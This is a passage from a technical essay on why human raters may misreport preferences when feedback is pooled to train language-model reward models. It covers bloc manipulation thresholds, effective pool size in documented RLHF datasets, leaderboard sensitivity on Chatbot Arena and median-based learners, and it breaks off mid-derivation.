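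If the penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie, raters misreport by an intermediate amount instead of either telling the truth or reporting the end of the scale. Suppose the penalty for a lie of size z is κz²/2. In a pool of K raters, the best lie then has size 1/(κK), or the largest size the scale allows if that is smaller. With κ = 0.01, raters who want 0.2 report 0.1 in a pool of 1,000, which makes the mean too low by 0.06. In a pool of 10,000, they report 0.19, and the mean is too low by 0.006.

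The weak point is that raters differ in how much they mind lying. As the pool grows, those who mind even slightly eventually stop lying, and only those who don't mind at all continue. If they make up a quarter of the group that wants 0.2, the mean settles at 0.49 instead of 0.52, and recruiting more raters from the same population won't bring it closer to 0.52.

Organisation can also lower c, the burden of misreporting, because one person can work out which false answers help and send instructions to everybody else. A committed campaigner may also compare c with what her whole group can achieve, 0.12, instead of with 0.0002.

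### Honesty for everybody at once

Nguyen and colleagues object to the existing large-market notions on similar grounds. If even a small fraction of people are not content with a nearly optimal report, the outcome may be far from what theory predicts. They therefore propose uniform strategyproofness, under which honesty is exactly optimal for everyone at once, with probability approaching 1 over the mechanism's own random draw.

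They use a randomly placed grid to assign bundles of goods, but the same method can make a shared policy meet the condition. Suppose the developer shifts a grid with step h by a random amount, then rounds the mean caution score to the nearest grid point. One report moves the mean by at most 1/K, so it can change the rounded score only if a boundary between two grid points lies within 1/K of the mean, which has probability at most 2/(Kh). With 10,000 raters and a step of 0.01, there is at least a 98% chance that no single rater can change the rounded score, and rounding shifts the outcome by at most 0.005.

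Rounding each coordinate of an averaged reward parameter works the same way, even if the policy always picks the top-scoring output. With a million raters, ten features, B = L = 1 and a step of 0.01, the chance that anybody can change the rounded parameter is at most 0.4%, and the rounding lowers average welfare by at most 0.032. With 4,000 features, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

Rounding to a shifted grid doesn't fix the caution example if raters answer before they know the shift. With 10,000 raters, reporting 0 instead of 0.2 lowers the mean by 0.00002 and has a 0.2% chance of lowering the rounded score by 0.01, so the expected change is still 0.00002. A rater who loses nothing by lying has the same reason to lie as before.

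If the developer announces the grid first, most lies become pointless, and even a partially honest rater will usually tell the truth. The exception is a group in which just enough members lie to move the mean across a boundary. Uniform strategyproofness covers every rater, but only for lies told one at a time. Any 500 of the raters who want 0.2 can always lower the rounded score by a full step if they report 0 together.

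### Blocs near the square root of K

Once the caution raters have all exaggerated, they would gain nothing by organising. Renault and Trannoy point out that in the equilibrium of the mean, no group can do better by changing its reports jointly. Organising matters far more when the policy picks the top-scoring output, because a block of reports may then decide the outcome, while a single report hardly ever does.

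*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* studies how large a block must be to manipulate the outcome under a broad class of voting rules. In these rules, each vote contributes a list of scores, and the outcome depends only on the order of the totals. Picking the output with the highest average reward is one such rule. Xia and Conitzer proved, under certain assumptions about how votes arise, that if the number of manipulators grows no faster than K^p for some p below 1/2, the probability that they can manipulate the outcome is at most of the order of K^(p − 1/2). With K = 10,000 and p = 1/4, ignoring constants, this gives a bound of about 0.1 for ten manipulators.

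Above the square root, the picture reverses. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, recount that a bloc which grows faster than √K, but more slowly than K, can almost certainly elect any candidate it likes once the electorate is large. They study the range in between, where the bloc has c√K members, and prove that its chance of success rises smoothly with c. Their conditions are:

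- the number of candidates is fixed and the rule treats all voters equally;
- votes are independent draws from one distribution, in which every ranking has at least some minimum probability;
- every candidate has a chance of winning that doesn't vanish as the electorate grows.

The smooth transition also requires a generalized scoring rule. Treating voters equally is not enough, because the odd-even rule does that and still lets one person switch the outcome in an electorate of any size.

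The square root arises because the sum of K independent preferences with mean zero typically differs from zero by an amount proportional to √K, so a bloc of about that size can outweigh everyone else. In an example with 10,000 raters and B = L = 1, the policy picks whichever of outputs A and B has the higher average reward. Each bloc member prefers A by 1 unit but can claim to prefer it by 2. The other raters' preferences are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1.

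| Bloc size | Chance of A if the bloc is honest | Chance of A if it exaggerates | Added by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 50.8% | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 69.2% | 84.2% | 15.0 points |
| 100 | 84.3% | 97.8% | 13.5 points |
| 200 | 97.8% | 99.997% | 2.2 points |

In a pool of K = 10,000 raters, a bloc of √K = 100, or 1%, gets the outcome it wants almost every time. Misreporting helps a bloc most at about 70 members, because larger blocs usually get that outcome by reporting honestly. In a pool of a million, a bloc needs 1,000 members, or 0.1%, to have the same influence. As the pool grows, a group of fixed size is less able to decide the outcome, but the share of raters needed to decide it shrinks.

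The general theorem is much less precise. Mossel and colleagues give a formula for a value of c that guarantees the bloc succeeds with a chosen probability. For three candidates, all rankings equally likely, and a probability of 90%, c is about 386. At K = 10,000 the bloc would need 38,600 members, more than the whole pool, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, although the direct calculation shows that 1% of the pool can be enough.

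The threshold is also far higher when the result isn't close. Suppose the other raters prefer A by 0.1 on average and the bloc prefers B by 1. An honest bloc then needs about 910 of the 10,000 raters (roughly 9%) to win, and one that exaggerates needs about 480 (roughly 5%). These percentages stay the same as the pool grows.

Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, covers both situations. If votes are independent but voters may differ in how they are likely to vote, the probability that a bloc can influence the outcome is either zero, exponentially small, or rises steeply once the bloc reaches the order of √K or the order of K. For many common rules, including Borda count, when a close result is among the possibilities, it is of the order of

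$$\min\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt K},\, 1\right)$$

for a bloc of s voters. Each extra member thus adds about as much as the one before, until the bloc reaches √K. Making the last-placed option win is harder. Under most rules that award points by rank, the probability is the same expression raised to the power m − 1, where m is the number of options. For ten voters among 10,000 and three options, this is about 0.01 instead of 0.1, again ignoring constants.

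Xia also considers a case where someone sees all the votes and then alters a fixed share of them. In that case, the probability that the resulting vote is open to manipulation no longer falls as K grows, even if the altered share is tiny and only one person is left to manipulate the vote.

A KL penalty makes a small bloc less effective. If s raters lie together, the odds between any two outputs change by a factor of at most e^(4BLs/(βK)). With B = L = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 1.5 for 100 liars among 10,000 raters and 1.04 for 1,000 liars among a million. A bloc needs on the order of βK raters to have much effect. But if the developer sets β = 1/√K, so that both the gain from a single lie and the policy's loss of reward vanish as K grows, βK is again √K. The bound for 100 liars among 10,000 raters is then 55.

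### Blocs that hold a fixed share of the data

Research on algorithmic collective action studies how a bloc of people who supply training data can steer a model by changing their data in an agreed way. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) builds on a framework by Hardt and others in which a collective controls a share α of the data. In one strategy, called signal planting, the collective's members add a chosen feature to their examples and give them all the same label, so that a classifier learns to associate the feature with that label.

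Gauthier and colleagues find that each feature has its own resistance. With unlimited data and a classifier that picks the most frequent label, the collective succeeds on a feature if

$$\alpha\, p > (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta$$

where p is the share of the collective's own examples that carry the feature. Δ is the lead of the strongest rival label over the target label on that feature, as a share of everyone else's examples. A rare feature is easy to capture because few honest examples stand in the way.

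Suppose a bloc of raters wants a chatbot to recommend a particular charity. One honest comparison in 1,000 includes a response recommending it, and honest raters reject that response 80% of the time, so Δ = 0.001 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.0006. If the bloc can get the charity into a tenth of its own comparisons, it needs 0.6% of the pool to succeed. If the charity came up in half of all honest comparisons, Δ would be 0.3, and the bloc would need 23% of the pool even if it got the charity into all its comparisons.

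This calculation treats a reward model as if it could score the charity separately from everything else. It also lets raters choose what they compare, as users do when they rate their own conversations. The developer can easily remove the advantage this gives a bloc by assigning comparisons at random. The bloc then sees the charity as rarely as everyone else does, so p is 0.001 as well, and the bloc needs 37.5% of the pool, however rare the feature is.

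A bloc with a fixed share of the data may become more dangerous as the pool grows, because its members can combine their data to estimate which strategy will work, and a bigger bloc estimates more accurately. A bloc that makes up 1% of the pool has 100 members in a pool of 10,000 and 10,000 members in a pool of one million. By the inequality that Gauthier and colleagues use, the smaller bloc can estimate a frequency to within 0.12 with 95% confidence, and the larger bloc to within 0.012. In their experiments on synthetic data, absolute size mattered as well as relative size, and they conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

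Several collectives may act at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) measures a collective's support by the combined size of all collectives with the same target, so two collectives with 3% each count as 6% if they want the same label. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees that a collective can calculate even if it knows nothing about the others, and tighter ones if it knows some totals. The guarantees depend on the collectives' sizes and how closely their goals agree, and they held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

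A developer can weaken blocs by limiting how strongly each example pulls on the model during training. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) test this in *Crowding Out the Noise*. To steer a model to a target of its choice, a bloc has to cancel the pull of everyone else's data and add its own. If it controls 1% of the data, its examples must pull on average 99 times as hard as the rest just to cancel them. Differentially private training caps the strength of each example's pull at C and then adds random noise. If the average pull of the other examples has strength g, the bloc needs a share of at least g/(C + g) to cancel it, which is 9% when g is a tenth of C and 1% when g is a hundredth of C.

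Averages that small arise when honest examples nearly cancel out, so a bloc can still easily sway a divided pool. In experiments with deep neural network classifiers on several datasets, Solanki and colleagues found that private training made collectives less successful, and their theoretical guarantee of a collective's success weakens as the privacy protection gets stronger. The limit applies to every example regardless of motive, so it also reduces the influence of a minority of raters who honestly hold an unusual view.

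## What breaks the protection in small or concentrated pools?

The bounds that shrink as 1/K assume that all K raters have equal influence. In practice, some raters answer far more comparisons than others, and a developer may trust some raters more. Let wᵢ be rater i's share of the training signal, with the shares adding up to 1. If the developer averages one parameter per rater, wᵢ is the weight on rater i's parameter. If all comparisons go into a single fit, wᵢ is the fraction that rater i answered.

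### Unequal shares

The earlier bounds still hold with the liar's own share, wᵢ, in place of 1/K, so they don't depend on anyone else's share. The liar can move any output's pooled reward by at most 2BLwᵢ, and under a policy with a KL penalty of weight β, she can gain at most (BL)²wᵢ/(4β) by lying.

Her chance of being pivotal also depends on how the other shares are spread. Suppose the policy picks whichever of outputs A and B has the higher pooled reward, and let xⱼ be how much rater j prefers A. The policy picks A if the weighted sum of the xⱼ is positive. If these preferences are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the sum has a standard deviation of σ√(Σwⱼ²). A lie that changes rater i's reported preference by δ moves the sum by wᵢδ, so it matters only if the sum was already that close to zero on the right side. The probability of this is about

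$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

With equal shares the second fraction is 1/√K, as before. The effective pool size is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

It equals K when all shares are equal and is smaller otherwise. Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure market concentration.

Suppose one of 40 raters supplies 20% of the signal and the other 39 split the rest equally, at about 2% each. The squared shares add up to 0.04 + 0.64/39 = 0.056, so the effective pool size is about 18. The large rater's worst-case influence is the same as that of one rater in an equal pool of five. The table compares the concentrated pool with an equal pool of 40, for B = L = 1 and β = 0.1.

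| | Each rater in an equal pool of 40 | The large rater | Each of the 39 small raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change in an output's pooled reward | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Upper bound on the gain from a lie, KL policy | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| Chance of deciding a weighted majority vote | 13% | 89% | 3.5% |
| Average gain from reporting a preference of 2 instead of 1, top-scoring output | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.034 |

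The third row assumes that everyone votes as if by tossing a coin, and the last assumes that preferences follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so both describe evenly divided pools.

In the worst case, the large rater can gain eight times as much from a lie as a rater in the equal pool, but her average gain is slightly lower. She gets her way 94% of the time by answering honestly, so exaggerating can add little. The pivot formula overstates her chances for this reason, as it works only for raters whose share is small compared with √(Σwⱼ²). Her average gain is much larger when the others lean against her. If they prefer B by 0.375 on average, exaggerating raises her chance of getting A from 22% to 78%. In an equal pool with the same leaning, exaggerating would raise a rater's chance by less than one percentage point.

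If one rater keeps a 20% share, recruiting more small raters increases her power over the outcome, because their disagreements cancel out more exactly. The effective size can never exceed 1/0.2² = 25, however many raters join. With thousands of others, she decides any majority vote that they split more evenly than 62.5% to 37.5%.

The effective size does limit each rater's share of the signal. No squared share can exceed the sum of all the squared shares, so no share can exceed 1/√K_eff. An effective size of 10,000 therefore rules out a rater with more than 1% of the signal. But one rater could still hold nearly 1%, about as much as each rater in an equal pool of 100, so a developer who wants a worst-case guarantee has to check the largest share separately.

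A developer can make the shares equal by capping the number of comparisons each rater answers, or by fitting one parameter per rater and averaging the parameters with equal weights. The second method gives a rater who answered five comparisons the same weight as one who answered 5,000, so the average is noisier.

### Rare topics

Shares can be equal overall but very unequal on a particular topic. Statisticians describe this with leverage, which in linear regression is how much the fitted value at an observation moves when the observed value there rises by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to the number of features in the model, d. With a million observations and ten features, the average leverage is 0.00001. But if only one observation contains a certain feature, its leverage is 1, and the model fits that observation exactly, however many others there are.

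Bradley-Terry models behave similarly. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a standard approximation for the effect of a single comparison on the fitted parameters. If the comparison's weight in the fit rises slightly, the parameters change at the rate

$$-H^{-1} g$$

where g is the slope of that comparison's loss and H is the curvature of the total loss. The slope is larger the more the answer surprises the model. The curvature in any direction comes only from comparisons whose responses differ in that direction, so H⁻¹ is large where there are few of them.

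Take a feature that is present in one response and absent from the other in n_f comparisons, and suppose that those pairs are alike in every other respect. If the model gives the response with the feature a probability p of winning, the curvature is n_f·p(1 − p). Reversing one answer then changes the feature's weight by about

$$\frac{1}{n_f\, p(1-p)}$$

which is 4/n_f when p is 1/2. The total number of comparisons does not appear in the formula.

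Suppose 10,000 raters answer a million comparisons, and only 50 of these test whether a chatbot should recommend a certain pesticide to beekeepers. One rater, a beekeeper, answers 20 of the 50, and 30 other raters answer one each. If everyone is honest, her answers split 10 to 10 and the total splits 25 to 25, so the feature gets a weight of zero. If she favours the pesticide all 20 times, the total becomes 35 to 15 and the weight rises to ln(35/15) ≈ 0.85. She supplied 0.002% of the data, but the effective pool size on this feature is only about 6.

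The random-rater result of Wojtowicz and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because the system in effect settles each choice by drawing a rater from the people who labelled that comparison. The beekeeper would settle 40% of the choices about the pesticide. A rater's overall share describes her influence only if that share is the same on every comparison.

A penalty on large weights limits this influence, but it also limits what the model can learn about the topic. With the earlier penalty of λ = 0.01, the 50 comparisons contribute too little to the average loss to outweigh the penalty, so the pesticide feature gets a weight of about 0.001 even after the beekeeper's lie. Honest answers about beekeeping would have just as little effect.

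A model with many features needs more raters for the same reason. The leverages of all answers add up to d, so each rater's answers have a total leverage of d/K on average. With d = 10 features and K = 10,000 raters, this is 0.001. With 4,000 features and the same number of raters, it is 0.4, roughly as if each rater alone determined two fifths of a feature.

### Weights that depend on the answers

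Developers often want to give more weight to raters who judge well. If developers infer how well raters judge from their answers, raters can misreport to gain influence, regardless of what they want the policy to do.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies a platform that asks workers questions such as whether a road is congested, takes a weighted average of their answers, and adjusts the weights once it learns the truth. Each worker reports a probability and wants as much weight as possible. In the paper's example, a worker gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome (which is 0 or 1), a weight of 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and no weight otherwise. If she believes the probability is 0.6 and reports it truthfully, she gets a weight of 0.5 with probability 0.6, so her expected weight is 0.3. If she exaggerates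 and reports 0.8, she gets a weight of 1 with the same probability, which doubles her expected weight to 0.6.

Two common methods of weighting workers can reward misreporting. Expectation-maximisation, which estimates the right answers and the workers' reliability together, rewards agreement with the majority, so a worker with an unusual opinion gains by hiding it. The Hedge method multiplies a worker's weight by e^(−η·loss), where the loss is the squared distance between her report and the outcome and η sets how fast the weights change. With η = 1, a worker who believes an event has probability 0.8 maximises her expected weight after one question by reporting about 0.9.

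Hao and Duan instead multiply the weight by 1 − α·loss, where α is a small step size. A worker who believes the probability is P and reports r expects a loss of

$$P(1-r)^2 + (1-P)r^2 = (r-P)^2 + P(1-P)$$

which is smallest when r = P. The expected weight falls in proportion to the expected loss, so honesty is optimal. The method needs a verified outcome, which a traffic sensor can supply some time later. Nobody can verify in this way which of two poems a rater really prefers.

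The proof also assumes that workers care only about their weight. A rater who cares about the policy could answer verifiable questions accurately to build up weight, then use it to lie about the questions that matter to her. This risk grows when learning succeeds, because the method is designed to match the most accurate single worker. In Hao and Duan's experiments, that worker's share rose above 0.9 when everybody gave feedback. The effective pool size is then at most 1/0.81, or about 1.2.

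For ordinary preferences, developers have to infer quality from something else. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to filter such votes. The two responses come from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

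$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The developer estimates η from each user's record and trains only on the votes of users who seem attentive enough.

The simplest version of this method assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose it is 0.7. A careful user with unusual tastes, who honestly prefers each model half the time, then looks exactly like someone clicking at random, and the filter would remove her votes. To look fully attentive, she would have to switch 20 votes in every 100 to the stronger model. (Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ differs between people.)

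Such filters also undo some of the guarantees for exactly truthful rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that drawing one rater by lot is strategyproof, but their proof requires that each rater's chance of being drawn not depend on the reports. It no longer applies if raters can improve their chances by agreeing with the majority.

### Groups that stay small

A developer can also set weights by profession, country or language before seeing any answers. Azevedo and Budish call mechanisms that treat groups differently in this way semi-anonymous, and their extension of strategyproofness in the large (SP-L) considers only lies within a group. Their theorem for envy-free mechanisms still holds, with nearly the same proof.

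The extension draws each person's group and preferences jointly from one distribution with full support. Every group therefore makes up a positive fraction of the population, and its expected size grows in proportion to K. The theorem does not cover a panel whose size stays fixed while the crowd grows.

Suppose a developer gives 12 doctors half the weight on medical questions and shares the other half among 3,988 members of the public. If group g has K_g members who split a total weight of W_g equally, then

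$$\frac{1}{K_{\text{eff}}} = \sum_g \frac{W_g^2}{K_g}$$

The effective size of this pool of 4,000 is 48. Recruiting a million more members of the public would leave it at 48, because the doctors' term, 0.25/12, doesn't change. Each doctor has the same worst-case influence as one rater in a pool of 24.

Even when a small group grows with the pool, protection improves slowly, because the general bound on how much a report can change the probability of an event depends on Kμ(θ), the expected number of raters who give the same report. If one rater in a thousand is a doctor, a pool of 4,000 contains about four doctors, and even fewer who would give any particular set of answers.

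### Documented pools

The early pools that trained well-known language models were small and uneven. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, reports 56 contractors, of whom the top five provided about half the data. The effective size of this pool is at most about 18, which assumes that the top five contributed equally and so did the other 51. At least one contractor must have supplied about 10% or more of the data. These shares cover both comparisons and demonstrations, in which contractors answered questions themselves, so the shares for comparisons alone may differ.

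OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the team was kept small to make it easier to communicate with people who did the work full-time. OpenAI chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This is an extreme case of learned weights, because a candidate who disagreed too often got a weight of zero. The number of contractors limits the effective size to about 40, and a single contractor with 20% of the data would have reduced it to 18.

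*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when Anthropic looked for the most prolific of the crowdworkers it had recruited for its first assistant, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The pool's effective size was therefore at most 31, however many others supplied the rest. Anthropic selected its regular workers by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement with its researchers, which gave them less reason to guess what the researchers would prefer.

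Newer research datasets have far more raters. PRISM (2024) has 1,500 participants, and Community Alignment has 3,603 across the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment and compares the three open datasets, with totals that can be used to calculate the mean number of comparisons per rater.

| Pool | Raters | What is known about shares | Effective size |
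|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | Top five gave about 50% | At most 18 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Only the number of raters | At most about 40 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 115 | About 20 gave roughly 80% at an early stage | At most 31 at that stage |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 comparisons, mean of 18 | At most 1,500 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 comparisons, mean of 65 | At most 3,603 |

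A few very prolific raters would normally pull the mean well above the median. In PRISM and Community Alignment the mean is slightly below it, so the effective sizes are probably not far under the limits in the table. The exact figure depends on how much the number of comparisons varies:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + c^2}$$

where c is the standard deviation of that number divided by its mean. If c were 0.5, the effective sizes would be 1,200 for PRISM and about 2,900 for Community Alignment. Both datasets record who gave each answer, so anyone can calculate c. Anthropic's public dataset does not.

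These pools are smaller on any particular subject. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that PRISM's organisers recruited census-matched samples of 300 people in each of two countries and ran 33 separate studies for the rest of the world, averaging about 27 people each. A reward model trained on the preferences of people in one of the countries covered by those smaller studies would depend on a pool smaller than InstructGPT's.

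Coverage is even thinner for individual prompts. In PRISM and in Anthropic's data, only one person judged the responses to each prompt, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. A model can generalise from similar prompts, so one person's answer rarely settles a question alone, but an unusual subject may have few similar prompts. Raters in all three datasets also wrote many of the prompts, so a rater can increase her share of the comparisons on a subject she cares about.

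### A few votes at the top of a leaderboard

Public leaderboards show that a few votes can matter even in a very large pool. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two language models' responses, and the site ranks the language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The ranking is in effect a reward model with one feature per language model, and picking the top-ranked language model is like picking the top-scoring output.

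Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again to confirm the change. In a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also searched for votes to reverse, which is closer to what a dishonest rater does. On the same data, reversing three votes changed the winner, as did adding nine.

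| Leaderboard | Votes | Removals that change the winner (Huang and colleagues) | Reversals that change the winner (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by language models | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

Both searches can miss a smaller set, so the true minimum may be lower than these numbers.

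The size of the pool explains little of the difference. Chatbot Arena has 17 times as many votes as MT-bench, but its winner depended on only two votes, while MT-bench's depended on 92. MT-bench compares only six models, using expert judges and 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the experts explain its stability. They also find that rankings are more sensitive when the scores are closer.

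The two decisive votes were both upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7b (ranked 45th). A vote's pull on the scores is proportional to the probability that the ranking model gave to the opposite result. If a strong language model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss therefore pulls 19 times as hard as a win. A voter who wants to demote a favourite does the most damage by voting against it when its opponent is weak, but a false vote is also least plausible then.

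The top two models must have been nearly tied. The dataset covers 64 models, so the average model appears in about 1,800 votes. For such a model, removing one upset loss raises its score by roughly 0.0025, so removing two closes a gap of about 0.005. With a gap that small, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that voters prefer the leader to the runner-up 50.1% of the time. GPT-4-1106-preview appeared in more votes than any other model, so the actual gap was probably even smaller. The average voter loses almost nothing when the two models change places, though a voter who strongly prefers one of them may still gain a lot.

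These are ex post results, because both searches examine all the votes before choosing which to change. Manipulation would be much harder for a voter without that knowledge. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 randomly chosen votes on Chatbot Arena, the overall order of the models hardly changed. In another test, their program received candidate comparisons one at a time, up to 120 per run, and selected whether and how to vote on each. The goal was to move a chosen model into or out of the top k, for various k, and the program used about 74 votes on average across the datasets. It had access to the current scores, much as a voter does when a leaderboard is public.

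One person could cast that many votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data do not identify voters and that the same person may have voted many times. Nobody can therefore calculate an effective pool size from these data, and 57,477 votes may come from far fewer people.

A developer can make single votes matter less by ignoring small leads. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested a stricter rule, under which a model overtakes the one above it only if their 95% confidence intervals no longer overlap. Overtaking then took 13 times as many changed votes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 12 reversed votes instead of 1, still only 0.02% of the votes.

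## Which pooling rules stay truthful without a large pool?

When a learner averages bounded rewards, one rater's influence is tightly limited only if the pool is large, so an effective pool of 18 raters still allows large gains from lying. Truthfulness under other rules depends much less on the number of raters, K, and more on how many comparisons each rater answers, whether the policy samples its outputs or always picks the top-scoring one, or how many outputs compete.

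### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a learner that fits a separate reward parameter to each rater's comparisons, then takes the median of the K parameters, feature by feature, instead of their average. Because the fitted parameters are uncertain, the learner puts a confidence region around each one. It scores each policy by its reward under the worst median for that policy that the regions allow, and picks the policy with the best score.

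Taking a median doesn't by itself prevent raters from gaining by lying. Suppose the choice is again between the balanced output, with features (1/2, 1/2), and the lopsided one, with features (3/4, 0), and three raters have the parameters (1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.5). The medians are 0.2 and 0.3, so the balanced output wins with a score of 0.25 to 0.15. Rater 1 prefers the lopsided output, which is worth 0.75 to her, to the balanced one, which is worth 0.65. If she reports (1, −0.3), the second median becomes −0.3, the balanced output's score falls to −0.05, and the lopsided output wins.

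She gains by lying because a policy with less of the second feature has more of the first. Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average feature vectors a policy can achieve fill a rectangular box. The developer can then set each feature anywhere between its minimum and maximum without affecting the others. The best policy sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so only the sign of each median matters. If the learner knows every reported parameter exactly, the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and honest reporting is optimal at any K. The 1/K limit on the welfare of strategyproof learners doesn't apply here, because its worst case involves mutually exclusive outputs.

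For a language model, the box is a strong assumption. With ten features, it requires a policy for each of the 1,024 combinations of extremes, including one whose answers are both as short and as thorough as possible. Adding features, the usual remedy for a poor linear fit, also conflicts with the assumption. If one feature is an answer's length and another is the square of its length, no policy can have a high average on the first and a low average on the second.

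### More comparisons or more raters?

With limited data, a small incentive to lie returns. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a lie gains a rater no more than a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

where d is the number of features and m the number of comparisons she answers. The coefficient κ is large if her comparisons cover some features poorly. If a feature differs between the two responses in only one comparison in 100, κ can be ten times as large as if it differed in all of them, and she then has to answer 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. She can't change κ by lying, because it depends on which pairs she sees and not on how she answers.

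K appears only inside the logarithm, so a larger pool makes the bound slightly weaker. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, increasing the pool from 40 to 4,000 raters loosens the bound by 13%.

The remaining incentive comes from the randomness in a rater's honest choices. Ignoring the confidence regions, suppose the policy can set a single feature to 1 or −1, and the other raters are evenly divided, so the sign of one rater's fitted weight decides which. Her true weight is 0.15, and in each of her comparisons exactly one response has the feature. If she answers honestly, she picks that response 53.7% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, there is about a 23% chance that her honest picks lead the policy to set the feature to −1, which lowers her utility by 0.3. Picking the response with the feature every time removes that risk and gains her about 0.07 on average.

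Raters with stronger preferences gain less from misreporting because the learner rarely gets their preferences wrong, and those with weaker preferences gain less because such errors harm them little. The largest possible gain in this example is about 0.68/√m for m comparisons, regardless of the number of raters. That is 0.068 with 100 comparisons and 0.0068 with 10,000.

The guarantee for everyone else depends on K in a less welcome way. If raters are honest, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average welfare, compared with the best policy, by a quantity of the order of

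$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}} + K\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

leaving out logarithms and data coverage. The first term is the error from using a median in place of a mean, and the second is the error from estimating each rater's parameter. Adding raters without adding comparisons per rater shrinks the first and increases the second, so it can make the guarantee worse. With d = 10 and K = 1,000, the first term is 0.1. Bringing the second down to 0.1 as well takes a billion comparisons per rater, ignoring constants. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset typically answered fewer than 70. With so few, the sum is smallest with two or three raters, and even then it is about 3, more than the whole range of rewards if B = L = 1.

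This is only an upper bound, and it can be far too pessimistic. If every rater's estimated weight on a feature is off by at most e, the median of those estimates is also off by at most e, however many raters there are. Suppose each rater's comparisons cover all the features well. Adding up the errors over d features then gives a second term of the order of

$$\sqrt{d}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt m}$$

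in which K no longer appears, apart from the logarithm. With ten features, 10,000 comparisons per rater are enough to bring this down to 0.1, again ignoring constants. (Kleine Buening and colleagues don't make this argument. Their own welfare bound needs good coverage only of the best policy's features, but their bound on lying needs it for every policy.) The constants can be large too. The estimation error contains a factor of about 5 if BL is 1 and about 150 if BL is 5, because people with very strong preferences give the same answer nearly every time, which makes the exact strength hard to estimate.

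More data can't always remove the first term, because it vanishes only if the median approaches the mean as the pool grows. In the college-advice example, four customers in five put a weight of −0.1 on the Pell Grant information and the fifth puts a weight of 2 on it. The mean is 0.32, but the median is −0.1 in a pool of any size, so the policy leaves the information out. Kleine Buening and colleagues state the lemma behind this term for any distribution without heavy tails, but it fails for this pool. The lemma holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around their mean. In a skewed pool, the learner's choices approach what a majority wants on each feature, which can be far from what maximises average welfare.

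### Copying a random rater

Standard RLHF keeps no record of who gave which label, yet it is exactly truthful at every K in the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues' random-rater result. In that setting, the system chooses between two responses with Bradley-Terry odds and faces the same mix of pairs as the raters did, so each choice in effect copies the label of a randomly drawn rater.

The result follows from the condition that defines the best fit. Let α_z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair z, let q(z) be how often that pair comes up, and let μ_z be the share of labels that favour its first response. At the best fit, the slope of the training loss is zero, which means that

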